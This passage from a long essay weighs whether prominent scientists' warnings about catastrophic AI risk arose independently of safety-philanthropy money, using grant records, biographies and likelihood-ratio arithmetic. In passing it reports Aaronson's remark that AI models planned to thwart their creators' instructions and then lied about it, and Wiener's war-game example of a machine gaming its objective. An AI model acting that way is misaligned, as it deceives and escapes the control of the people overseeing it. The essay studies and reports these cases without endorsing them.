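Open Philanthropy added that there were more minor social ties. It believed the panel had judged proposals on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing safety field. One of its own advisers had sat on the panel, however, so it was hardly a neutral judge. FLI also had ties to two institutions that shared the largest grant. Musk advised CSER, and Dewey was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute.

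Most of the organisations on the list employed people who were worried about AI long before 2015. The ties give reason to question whether those organisations deserved the money, but not where their staff's concern came from. The source of concern is an open question for other recipients, such as the professors of computer science, but Open Philanthropy's list names no institutional ties for them.

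### Who received the grants

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* names all 37 project leaders and summarises their plans. The leaders can be sorted roughly by what they had said or done about catastrophic risk before their grants.

| Before the grant | Project leader | Funded project |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on AI risk already | Nick Bostrom, Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy |
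| | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Simple models of machines that let people correct their goals |
| | Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Forecasting when AI will match human abilities |
| Established academic with a record of concern | Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Machines that learn what people want |
| | Bart Selman, Cornell | Whether superhuman AI is feasible, and how fast it could arrive |
| Established academic with no known earlier warning | Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | AI that acts cautiously in unfamiliar situations |
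| | Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Robots that explain their decisions |
| | Francesca Rossi, Padua | Ethical rules for groups of people and machines |
| | Michael Wellman, Michigan | Risks to financial markets from automated traders |
| | Vincent Conitzer, Duke | AI that can make moral judgements |

Open Philanthropy later counted eight grants to people or organisations within the effective altruism community, and separately mentioned two to the Center for Applied Rationality and a summer school it ran, for a total of about ten of the 37. Several of the recipients would probably have done similar work without the programme. Some of these grants were modest. Grace's was $49,310, enough for a part-time researcher for a year (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

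Russell is the only established computer scientist on the list with a public warning that clearly predates the programme. The evidence for Selman is weaker. He had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, and helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. This shows that he took the subject seriously, but not that he feared a catastrophe. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, had just published a book about keeping technology under human control, though it was not only about AI.

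Roughly sixteen project leaders were university computer scientists not known for warning about catastrophic AI risk. Any of them would no longer count as a newcomer to the issue if an earlier statement of concern came to light. The remaining winners included lawyers, economists and young researchers who don't fit well into any of these categories.

The newcomers helped FLI show other academics that safety was a respectable subject. Dietterich was president of the AAAI, Veloso was a past president, and Rossi was president of the organisation behind the conference where Russell had given his warning in 2013. FLI quoted all three in its announcement. It doesn't seem to have required grantees to express alarm. It gave $69,000 to Moshe Vardi of Rice University for a meeting on AI and jobs, although he criticised the media's "typically-alarmist" coverage in his proposal.

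### What the newcomers said

Dietterich's views are the easiest to compare, because GiveWell interviewed him eight months before the Puerto Rico conference. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he raised the dangers of AI-enabled crime and of autonomous weapons in the hands of enemies or criminals. He did not rule out a chain reaction in which machines repeatedly made themselves more intelligent, but he saw no evidence that one was likely. He said that most intelligent systems ran out of memory. For example, an assistant he had helped to build for the US military's research agency filled its disks after about a week.

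When he won his grant in July 2015, Dietterich complained that press coverage of the programme was misleading. In a statement that the blog Etopia News (2015) quoted, he said intelligence was not a single quantity on which machines would one day overtake people. He also rejected the idea that growing AI capabilities would be the main cause of a loss of control. Ordinary software bugs could also cause one, he said, and computers might become harder to switch off as engineers protected them against attack. He accepted that capability would be the cause in some scenarios, and said some other grantees would study these.

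Dietterich had held much the same position fifteen months earlier, in July 2015. By then he had attended FLI's conference and won a grant from it, and he used the occasion to play down the danger that worried FLI most. The grant clearly didn't make him agree with FLI right away, but the two statements are too close to the award to rule out a slower effect over the three years that followed.

There is much less evidence of Veloso's views on catastrophic risk, and the timeline so far has none from before or after the grant. In the announcement she said only that she was glad of the chance to make AI robots more transparent. Her project summary describes robots that people can question and correct, and it doesn't mention superhuman AI. She and Dietterich also discussed the programme with Max Tegmark, FLI's president, on the NPR show *On Point*, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer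 2015 Newsletter* (2015). That broadcast is the obvious next source to check.

Rossi had more contact with worried people than most of the newcomers did, since she helped organise the Puerto Rico conference and sat on a panel there about human-level AI. Commenting on the grants, she said the programme filled a funding gap because it combined safe AI with work across several disciplines. She may also have been worried, but that remark doesn't show it.

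Even some participants in workshops the programme funded did not adopt its main concern. Wallach's $180,000 grant supported workshops at the Hastings Center, an ethics research institute. The center's resulting report, *Control and Responsible Innovation*, describes some participants as focused on controlling future superintelligence, but many others as working on the safety of nearer-term systems. Participants also disagreed about whether the nearer-term work would help with superintelligence at all.

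### Who signed the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is explicitly about extinction, whereas the 2015 letter could be read as a call for better software. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says that staff verified signatures by email or personal contact.

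At least six of the 37 project leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*: Russell, Selman, Conitzer, Wellman, Brian Ziebart and Jacob Steinhardt. This count doesn't show that any of the other 31 refused to sign.

Three of the six were already engaged with the subject when the programme began. Russell and Selman had been involved for years, and Steinhardt had interviewed Russell about it for GiveWell in 2014. That leaves at least three of the roughly sixteen newcomers who later signed a warning: Conitzer, Wellman and Ziebart. Ziebart was still an associate professor in 2023, so he was hardly an established researcher when he won his grant. Conitzer and Wellman are therefore the clearest cases of senior newcomers who later signed.

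Their signatures show what they were willing to endorse in 2023, but not when they came to believe it or why. By then, almost eight years had passed since the grants and six months since ChatGPT's release. Peter Norvig and Andrew Barto, who led none of the 2015 projects, signed the same statement. Grant recipients may also have been more likely to be invited to sign, because the programme had introduced them to people who cared about the subject.

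It would help to know how often similar researchers signed without a grant. The best comparison would be with the 38 or so finalists who didn't get grants, since they had also shown enough interest to write a full proposal. Open Philanthropy said it could not share the rejected proposals, so outsiders don't have the names. With the names, the cleanest test would compare the eight or so projects that won only because of Open Philanthropy's money with the eight that ranked just below them. But if about one in six people signed, each group would contain only one or two signatories, and a difference between them could easily be chance.

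Counting signatures on the 2015 letter would be even less informative, since signing it required no sacrifice and it didn't mention extinction. A grant winner who signed it in January 2015 and the extinction statement in 2023 may have been worried all along or changed his mind in between.

### Borrowed vocabulary or existing doubts

A critic could say that FLI paid researchers to describe their work in its vocabulary. Three hundred groups applied within about six weeks of Musk's announcement, and it is hard to believe that so many already wanted to work on preventing a catastrophe. Some of the winning summaries support this view. Conitzer's includes the hope that advanced AI will act ethically and so be "more robust and beneficial", which is nearly the programme's slogan. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford proposed a code of ethics for AI research, with medicine, driverless vehicles and automated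 trading as the main examples. He added that his team would explore whether such codes might reduce the risks of research into superintelligence.

Eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy said it had become more concerned about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It didn't name any projects. A funder has little to gain from admitting this, so the remark deserves some weight.

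Others might answer that many of these researchers already doubted AI's reliability but lacked the money to act on their doubts. Dietterich told GiveWell in 2014 that funding agencies were less interested in safety than in improving AI's basic abilities, and that grants would probably attract academics to the subject. He was already studying how machines could judge the limits of their own competence, and his winning project on unfamiliar situations was a natural next step. He also mentioned that Dan Weld of the University of Washington had examined how hard it would be to make machines obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people. Weld's 2015 grant was for planning software that could recognise harmful side effects.

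For Dietterich and Weld, existing doubts explain more than borrowed vocabulary does, because their work came before the grants. Wooldridge's sentence about superintelligence looks more like an addition for the funder. But the documented doubts were mostly about machines that fail in unfamiliar situations or ignore side effects, and a researcher can take those problems seriously for a whole career without expecting machines to kill everyone. Borrowed vocabulary need not lead to alarm either, because someone who relabels a project to win $50,000 a year has satisfied the funder once the proposal is accepted and has no need to warn the public about extinction eight years later.

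The grants may have had a slower effect by bringing people together. Recipients reported to FLI every year, and in January 2017 FLI held a two-day workshop for them just before its Asilomar conference (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). Anyone who attended would have heard the case for catastrophic risk from people who believed it. Conitzer and Wellman are the best people to study for this effect. If their papers and talks between 2016 and late 2022 show growing concern about losing control of advanced AI, contact through the programme is a plausible cause. If the concern first appears in 2023, ChatGPT is the more likely explanation, as it was for Bengio.

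## Senior researchers who warned without safety-philanthropy money

Some senior scientists warned about AI when no safety philanthropy was paying for their work. Something other than that money must have alarmed them, and it may have alarmed Bengio and the 2015 grant winners too. Funding may still have changed other researchers' minds.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Three mathematicians raised the subject decades before anyone offered money for work on it. The earliest was Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. The BBC broadcast his talk *Can digital computers think?* on 15 May 1951. He spent most of it arguing that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain, then turned to why people disliked the idea. A machine that could think might outthink us, he said, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept control by switching off the power at strategic moments, he added,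 they would feel humbled as a species. He thought the danger would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it came at all.

That was a mild warning. Turing was explaining what he considered an irrational objection, and he ended by recommending the attempt to build a thinking machine as a way to learn how people think. He went further at about the same time in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a presentation for a radio discussion programme. He expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly and eventually to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. That counts as a warning of catastrophic risk, although Turing did not propose doing anything about it.

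Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that a machine will pursue the goal it has, which may differ from the one its owners meant to give it. For example, if a government builds a machine to win a war game and the scoring rules leave out some of what the country cares about, the machine may find a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country. Wiener also warned that people might be too slow to intervene, like the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. He reached this argument without modern AI or a safety funder, and Russell's later argument about incomplete goals is very similar.

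I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought this explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", so it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

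Good's 1965 paper, which Russell quoted in Beijing, was more hopeful than the usual quotation suggests. According to Gizmodo, Good opened it by writing that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Writers often quote his famous sentence about the last invention people need ever make without its second half, which adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good later became more pessimistic, and in a 1998 autobiographical note he suspected that "survival" in his opening line should be replaced by "extinction".

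Turing, Wiener and Good could not have been hoping for a grant from a safety philanthropy. Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, and Good wrote his note before Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute or the Survival and Flourishing Fund existed. Their cases show that a scientist can become concerned just by thinking about what a capable machine would do.

Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the danger is real. They could not have seriously tested the argument on the machines of their time, and Good had probably discussed thinking machines with Turing during or after the war. Later writers have also had more reason to quote these three than to quote any colleagues who considered the idea and dismissed it.

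### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton is the most often cited example of a scientist who became alarmed without safety-philanthropy funding. Unlike the three mathematicians, he could judge working systems, many of which built on his own neural network research.

Hinton had accepted part of the argument years before he warned about AI. Raffi Khatchadourian watched him talk with Nick Bostrom at a scientific meeting and described the conversation in a profile of Bostrom in *The New Yorker* in November 2015. Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect the kind of AI they were discussing before 2070, and that he thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton replied that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He continued his research anyway because he found the prospect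 of discovery "too sweet".

By 2023 he thought the danger was much closer. In an interview that CBS broadcast on 25 March, while he still worked at Google, he said it was not inconceivable that AI would wipe out humanity. He had previously expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less.

Hinton's resignation from Google became public at the start of May. The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* reports that he then called it quite conceivable that humanity was "a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He said he had believed until very recently that the existential danger was far off. At the end of the month, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

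Hinton's other warnings that week were about misinformation, lost jobs and the violence that growing inequality might cause, which are serious harms but not catastrophic risks as defined earlier. His older objections to military AI don't clearly count either. Bengio told The Irish Times that Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in 1987 partly because the US military provided much of his funding and he worried about the use of AI in war. In 2018 he objected to Google's work with the military. More than 4,000 of his colleagues had signed an open letter, but he raised the matter privately with Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder.

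This habit of keeping complaints about an employer private makes his silence before 2023 hard to interpret. He may have been worried for longer than his public statements suggest. But his 2015 remarks fit well with his later account that he took the problem of control seriously but expected it to arise only in the distant future.

#### Google's money

Until he resigned from Google, Hinton's financial interests lay with the AI industry. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company he had founded with two graduate students, for $44 million. The company had no products, and Google outbid Microsoft, DeepMind and Baidu for the three researchers' expertise. Hinton joined Google that March as a vice president and engineering fellow, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*. He divided his time between Google and the university for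 the next ten years.

Hinton gave up a senior job so that he could speak more freely, and there is no sign that a safety philanthropy had offered him anything. A desire for money is therefore a poor explanation of his warnings. Bengio thought Hinton could have spoken out without leaving but was too loyal to do so.

Hinton's sacrifice was limited, because he was 75 and already had his share of the sale. He probably wasn't trying to help Google, since he resigned so publicly over the dangers of AI. A sceptic could still argue that warnings about immensely powerful AI are good publicity for the companies building it, and that Hinton may still have owned Google shares. He was also fairly mild in his comments about Google, saying it had been very responsible until competition from Microsoft and OpenAI left it little choice.

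Google later gave the University of Toronto $10 million for a professorship in Hinton's name, and the university matched it. The money will fund another researcher's work, so it doesn't count as income for Hinton. But the gift suggests that he still had the company's goodwill after his warnings.

#### The Good Ventures gift

Hinton's AI safety work now has safety-philanthropy funding. On 7 January 2026, the University of Toronto's Faculty of Arts and Science announced a US$700,000 gift from Good Ventures to support it (Goldberg, 2026). The university's main site repeated the news nine days later in *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). The money goes through the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, where his safety work at the university is based.

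The gift supports advocacy rather than research. According to the University of Toronto, it lets Hinton choose the events and conversations that will do the most to advance the cause. Neither announcement says whether he receives any of it as personal income. The gift is about forty times the $17,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for publicizing Russell's book, and both came from the same couple's fortune.

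Neither announcement gives the date of the award or the number of years it covers, and the foundation may have approved it months earlier. An older copy of Open Philanthropy's list of grants to the university doesn't include the gift, so it doesn't help date it. The list has three other grants: $520,000 for machine learning research, $80,000 for alignment research and $40,000 for a forecasting platform. Their titles do not name Hinton, and several professors at Toronto work on AI safety. If one of these grants paid for his own research before March 2023, he would no longer be an example of a scientist who spoke up without such funding.

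Judging by the known dates, the gift could not have caused his concern, because it became public almost three years after his first clear warning. He also had little reason to invent a fear of extinction in the hope of such a gift. Safety philanthropies already had plenty of money in 2023, so he could in principle have hoped for one, but he was a wealthy scientist with a senior post at Google, and the gift paid for travel and public speaking three years later.

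### Douglas Hofstadter and John Hopfield

Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a well-known book about minds and machines. Melanie Mitchell recalls in her 2019 book on AI that in 2014 he told a group of Google engineers he was terrified. His main fear then was that human creativity would prove easy to copy, which would be painful for people who value it but not a catastrophe in the sense used here. By mid-2023 he was saying that progress in AI had undermined some of his core beliefs, and that something far more intelligent than people might soon eclipse them and become incomprehensible to them.

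Hofstadter's comment comes closer to a warning about losing control, though he was describing dread more than a particular route to disaster. He had doubted for decades that methods like those behind ChatGPT could produce real intelligence. His change of mind is more credible because it meant admitting he might have been wrong.

John Hopfield, a Princeton physicist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton for early work on neural networks. In March 2023 he signed the same open letter as Bengio, which raised the possibility of losing control of civilization. After winning the prize, he said that as a physicist he was very unnerved by a technology whose limits he did not understand well enough. He was 89 and retired when he signed the letter, so he had no obvious need for a laboratory grant.

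No one has yet properly checked the common assumption that both men are unfunded. For now, their cases are weaker evidence than Hinton's, whose later funding is at least partly documented.

### Scott Aaronson

Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin also received philanthropic funding late. He is best known for his work on quantum computing and computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Good Ventures confirms that Open Philanthropy recommended $1,650,000 over three years for research he leads on AI safety and complexity theory. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* (2026), a copy of the funder's database entry, dates the grant to May 2025.

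Aaronson announced the grant in a blog post, *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, apparently in April. If that date is right, he knew about the money before the month the database lists for it.

Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 to study the theory of AI safety, so a company paid for his move into the subject about three years before a philanthropy supported it. One of his projects there was a watermark, a hidden signal that helps people identify text written by AI. He says OpenAI never used it, partly because it feared losing customers.

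Aaronson also had close contact with people who were already worried. He writes that he was following his former student Paul Christiano in bringing complexity theory to AI safety. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, which now works closely with Aaronson's group. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the two students who had started DNNresearch with Hinton, also influenced him. In 2022, Sutskever and others argued to Aaronson that mathematical proof matters more than usual for safety, because it isn't enough to try something and see it work.

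He is a less convincing example of someone who warned of catastrophe. In March 2023, the month of Hinton's CBS interview, he published a blog post explaining why he was not terrified of AI. When he announced the grant two years later, he wrote that AI models had already planned to thwart their creators' instructions and then lied about it. He expected such abilities to cause havoc within a few years and worried about AI helping anyone make chemical weapons. But he left open whether AI would be good or bad for civilization, and he described the "AI doomers" as a group he didn't belong to.

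He already had the grant when he made those stronger remarks. His case therefore shows that a senior researcher can take up AI safety before safety philanthropy funds it, but it is weak evidence about whether such a researcher will come to fear a catastrophe.

### Two tests for "unfunded"

"Unfunded" can mean that a researcher has never received safety-philanthropy money, or only that they had none when they first warned publicly. The list differs greatly depending on which definition is used.

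| Researcher | First clear public warning | First known safety-philanthropy money | Never funded | Unfunded when first speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1951 | None existed | Yes | Yes |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Norbert Wiener | 1960 | None existed | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | 2013 | 2015 | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | March 2023 | Announced January 2026 | No | Yes, on present evidence |
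| John Hopfield | March 2023 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Mid-2023 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Yoshua Bengio | March 2023 | July 2017 | No | No |

Only the three mathematicians pass the "never funded" test, and all of them are dead. Hofstadter and Hopfield would bring the number to five if a proper search found no grants. The three mathematicians, Russell and Hinton pass the "unfunded when first speaking" test, and the same search could raise that number from five to seven. The table leaves out Aaronson because he gave no clear warning of catastrophe before his grant.

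Other candidates probably include Peter Norvig and Andrew Barto, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, though either could have received safety-philanthropy money by then. Norvig is also Russell's co-author, so even if he had received no grants, his concern might not be independent of Russell's.

To judge where a belief came from, it makes more sense to ask whether researchers had funding when they first spoke than whether they ever received it. The Good Ventures announcement did not change the reasons Hinton had in March 2023, but under the "never funded" test, his earlier warning would have lost its value on the day of the announcement.

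The "never funded" test also becomes harder to pass as safety philanthropies grow, because they look for eminent scientists who are already concerned, as Open Philanthropy did when it chose Russell. The only alarmed scientists without grants may soon be those who refuse them, don't need them or haven't attracted a funder's attention. A shrinking list of unfunded scientists would then mostly reflect the funders' success in recruiting.

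The "never funded" test is more useful for judging what a scientist says now, because someone who has never had a grant has none to lose. They may still hope for one, though, and that possibility also weakens the other test for recent warnings.

#### Contact with people already worried

Neither test rules out network contact, and in recent cases safety-philanthropy money may have paid for that contact. If a student on a safety fellowship persuades a professor who has never had a grant, the money has helped spread the concern, even though the professor had no financial reason to agree. Turing, Wiener and Good could not have been influenced this way, because safety philanthropy did not exist when they wrote their early warnings.

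Hinton could have heard the concern from several people. He had talked to Bostrom by 2015, and his close friend Bengio signed the open letter three days before the CBS interview. The Irish Times also reports that an unnamed academic colleague convinced him to speak out. That report is about his decision to go public, so he may already have been worried when they talked. If the colleague also persuaded him that the danger was near, his warning would be less independent than it seems, and it would matter who the colleague was and whether a safety philanthropy had funded their work.

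## What the order of events proves about independence

People who argue about these scientists seldom say how the scientists became worried. Critics of safety philanthropy mostly write about lobbying and public opinion, while those who cite Russell, Bengio and Hinton as confirmation mostly point to how many eminent researchers are worried. Each side has a good case, but neither case is relevant to independence without a claim about where the concern came from.

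### What the critics claim

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires from the effective altruism movement. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in far more than safety philanthropy, so the comparison is weak evidence for his claim. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Even if Sacks is right, his claim is about the public and would not explain why a senior scientist became alarmed.

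Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has made the most detailed case. In *2023*, her account of that year's "AI panic" for the technology site Techdirt, she urged readers to follow the money. She counted half a billion dollars that effective altruist organisations, mainly Open Philanthropy, had spent on existential risk from AI since 2014. By 2025 she put the donors' total above $1 billion and described a movement built from the top down.

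Her best evidence about experts concerns the two open letters of 2023. The Future of Life Institute organised one and the Center for AI Safety the other, and she calculates that each organisation got about nine-tenths of its money from a single donor. She names Musk as the Future of Life Institute's donor, but that can't be right for every year, because Buterin's gift was far larger. Even so, a reader could accept that every signatory was sincere and still suspect that donors decided which sincere scientists made the headlines. That is a fair point about publicity, but it doesn't explain what convinced the scientists.

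Weiss-Blatt adds that many people who signed the first letter, which called for a pause, did not believe AI threatened human existence and wanted to draw attention to other risks. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence that the signer held that belief. This matters little for Bengio, who explained his fears in an essay five months later, but more for Hopfield, whose other known statement is less explicit.

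In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt argues that effective altruism attracts newcomers with charity for the poor and then leads the keenest of them towards concern about existential risk. This account of persuasion fits students and young donors much better than professors in their fifties and sixties, who did not come to AI risk by that route.

Weiss-Blatt has also found donors paying for messages directly. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she notes that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, partly for "messaging cohesion" among those worried about existential risk. By her account, Stop AI is an exception. The San Francisco Bay Area protest group, whose members say they expect to die, runs on volunteers and has no such donors.

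*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) is about policy staff. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that lawmakers would neglect harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, came closest to a claim about the origin of people's views when he called it smart to reach students early, because their viewpoints then stay fixed for a long time. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that it also funds people who don't share its concerns about catastrophic risk, and the 2015 grants support his claim.

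Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, made a different charge in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. She argued that effective altruism's ideology was driving the whole field's research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems. The essay appeared on 30 November 2022, months before Bengio or Hinton raised the alarm, so she can't have been explaining their change of mind.

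Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later argued that the wish to build artificial general intelligence has roots in the twentieth-century eugenics movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, summarises their argument. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought, from transhumanism to longtermism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Even if it is, Gebru and Torres are explaining why people want to build such machines, and only indirectly why some computer scientists fear them.

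According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities and government. A critic can argue strongly from this that money spent on contact with researchers could sway a professor who never received a grant. Krueger's meetings at Mila and Hinton's talk with Bostrom could be examples of such contact. Even a complete list of grants to the professors can't refute this argument.

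### What people who cite the converts claim

The blogger Scott Alexander remembered when people dismissed AI risk as a worry for internet cranks. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander (2015) answered journalists who had written that genuine AI researchers were unconcerned. He listed twelve researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or extreme risk, and wrote that leading researchers had helped to raise the issue "from the very beginning". In a *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, Alexander (2020) called Russell's book "crystallized proof" that top scientists thought AI safety worth writing about.

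Alexander's quotations refute the claim that no real expert is worried, since one eminent believer is enough to do so. They don't show that the experts reached their views independently, and some of them suggest that not all did. Russell credits Omohundro, who is also on the list. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, begins by calling Russell's concerns reasonable. Andrew Davison, who studies robot vision at Imperial College London, credits both a popular book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and his own view of progress in his field. Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass people and was glad of it, so his view hardly counts as a warning.

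Dafoe and Russell also cited expert opinion in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote that many prominent AI experts had recognised the possibility that AI poses an existential risk, and they traced the problem to Norbert Wiener in 1960. Wiener's concern is more clearly independent of the modern safety-funding network than any living expert's, because it predates that network.

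Funders have circulated these endorsements too. Krakovna (2015) recommended Alexander's list in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, posted on the Future of Life Institute's website in May 2015, while the institute was choosing its first grant winners. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* cites Russell as sharing Bostrom's worry about machines with badly chosen goals. A reader who treats Russell's opinion and his funder's judgement as independent may be counting part of his opinion twice.

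### Three explanations for the same dates

A scientist's concern could have come about in three ways. Money from a safety philanthropy may have produced it, people who were already worried may have persuaded the scientist without funding, or the scientist may have reached it alone by reasoning about the evidence. In practice these causes often mix, but the arithmetic is clearer if we first treat them separately.

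A likelihood ratio can compare any two of them. It is

P(evidence | explanation A) ÷ P(evidence | explanation B),

where the upright bar means "if this explanation is true". Suppose the evidence is that the concern came first and the money later. If the scientist got there alone, that order might have a probability of 0.9. It falls short of 1 because an unworried professor may accept a safety grant for the sake of an interesting problem and become alarmed years later for other reasons. If money caused the concern, the probability might be 0.1. It is above zero because the hope of a grant can work on someone before the grant arrives. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the order favours solitary reasoning over money by nine to one.

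Researchers who were persuaded by others, without being paid, would also voice concern before receiving funding. If the probability of that order is 0.9 under both persuasion and solitary reasoning, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the order doesn't favor either explanation.

A critic's view before and after learning the order shows what this means in practice. The starting percentages here are invented, like the probabilities.

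| Explanation | Critic's view before | Probability of "concern first" | Critic's view after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money produced the concern | 50% | 0.1 | 10% |
| People persuaded the scientist without money | 40% | 0.9 | 72% |
| The scientist got there alone | 10% | 0.9 | 18% |

The critic should mostly give up the idea that money bought the belief. But most of that probability shifts to persuasion, which the critic still thinks is four times as likely as solitary reasoning. Proving only that Russell's grants came after he voiced concern therefore raises the critic's estimate that he reached the belief independently from 10% to 18%.

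To tell whether scientists were persuaded by others or reached their concern alone, we need evidence about the content of that concern. Suppose a persuaded scientist has a 0.8 chance of citing Bostrom or Omohundro in early warnings, and a solitary one has a 0.3 chance, since scholars also credit people who reached the same conclusion earlier. A citation is then about 2.7 times as likely from a persuaded scientist as from a solitary one. Russell cited both. Reading is probably a common route for others too. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior official at Open Philanthropy who posts as lukeprog, has written that many of the people behind concrete progress on worst-case AI risks had read about them years before.

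### Hidden grants, hoped-for grants and selection

The ratio of 9 depends on two assumptions that could be wrong: that the search found every early grant, and that scientists had little funding to hope for when they first voiced concern.

A search that misses early grants can make concern appear to have come before money when it did not. If the search misses one early grant in five and money caused the concern, the probability that the record shows "concern first" rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28. For a scientist who reached the concern alone, it rises only from 0.9 to 0.92. Hinton's timeline has this weakness because nobody has shown whose research Open Philanthropy's three grants to Toronto supported.

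The hope of a grant does more to weaken the order of events as evidence of independence. With hundreds of millions of dollars on offer, researchers are likely to voice concern before they are funded even if money is the cause. The table uses a probability of 0.6 for this case.

| Situation | Probability if alone | Probability if money was the cause | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete search, little money to hope for | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
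| Search misses one early grant in five | 0.92 | 0.28 | 3.3 |
| Complete search, plenty of money to hope for | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Both problems | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.4 |

For Russell in August 2013, even the first row probably gives too much weight to the money explanation. There was so little funding to hope for then that 0.02 seems more reasonable than 0.1, and the lower figure would raise the ratio to 45. A professor who first warns of catastrophe in 2027 will be near the bottom of the table, even if the warning is honest.

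Bengio received his grant before he voiced concern, which is evidence against his having become concerned independently. The strength of that evidence depends on how often unworried scientists receive safety grants. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme shows that this was not rare, so a reasonable guess is that the probability of the grant coming first is 0.3 if he became concerned independently and 0.9 if the grant persuaded him, a likelihood ratio of three to one in favour of the grant having persuaded him.

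The length of the gap, however, suggests that the 2017 grant did not cause his alarm. If it had, it would be strange for the alarm to appear only after five years, within months of ChatGPT. If that timing has a probability of 0.05 if the grant caused his alarm and 0.5 if progress in AI did, it favours progress in AI by ten to one. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour progress in AI by a little over three to one. A reader who thinks the grant influenced him slowly would raise the 0.05 and could bring the result close to even.

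Critics point out that worried scientists tend to have safety grants. Funders who look for worried scientists, as Open Philanthropy did when it chose Russell, would produce that overlap even if no grant had ever changed a scientist's mind. Politico found a similar preference in a 2022 document about the Washington fellowship, which mentioned candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the fellowship valued ideological diversity, so the preference was not a strict filter.

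But selection gives defenders of these scientists' independence little support. Because funders choose scientists who have already voiced concern, the concern will almost certainly come before the funding, whether a scientist was persuaded by others or reached the view alone. The order of events therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

### When a second expert adds evidence

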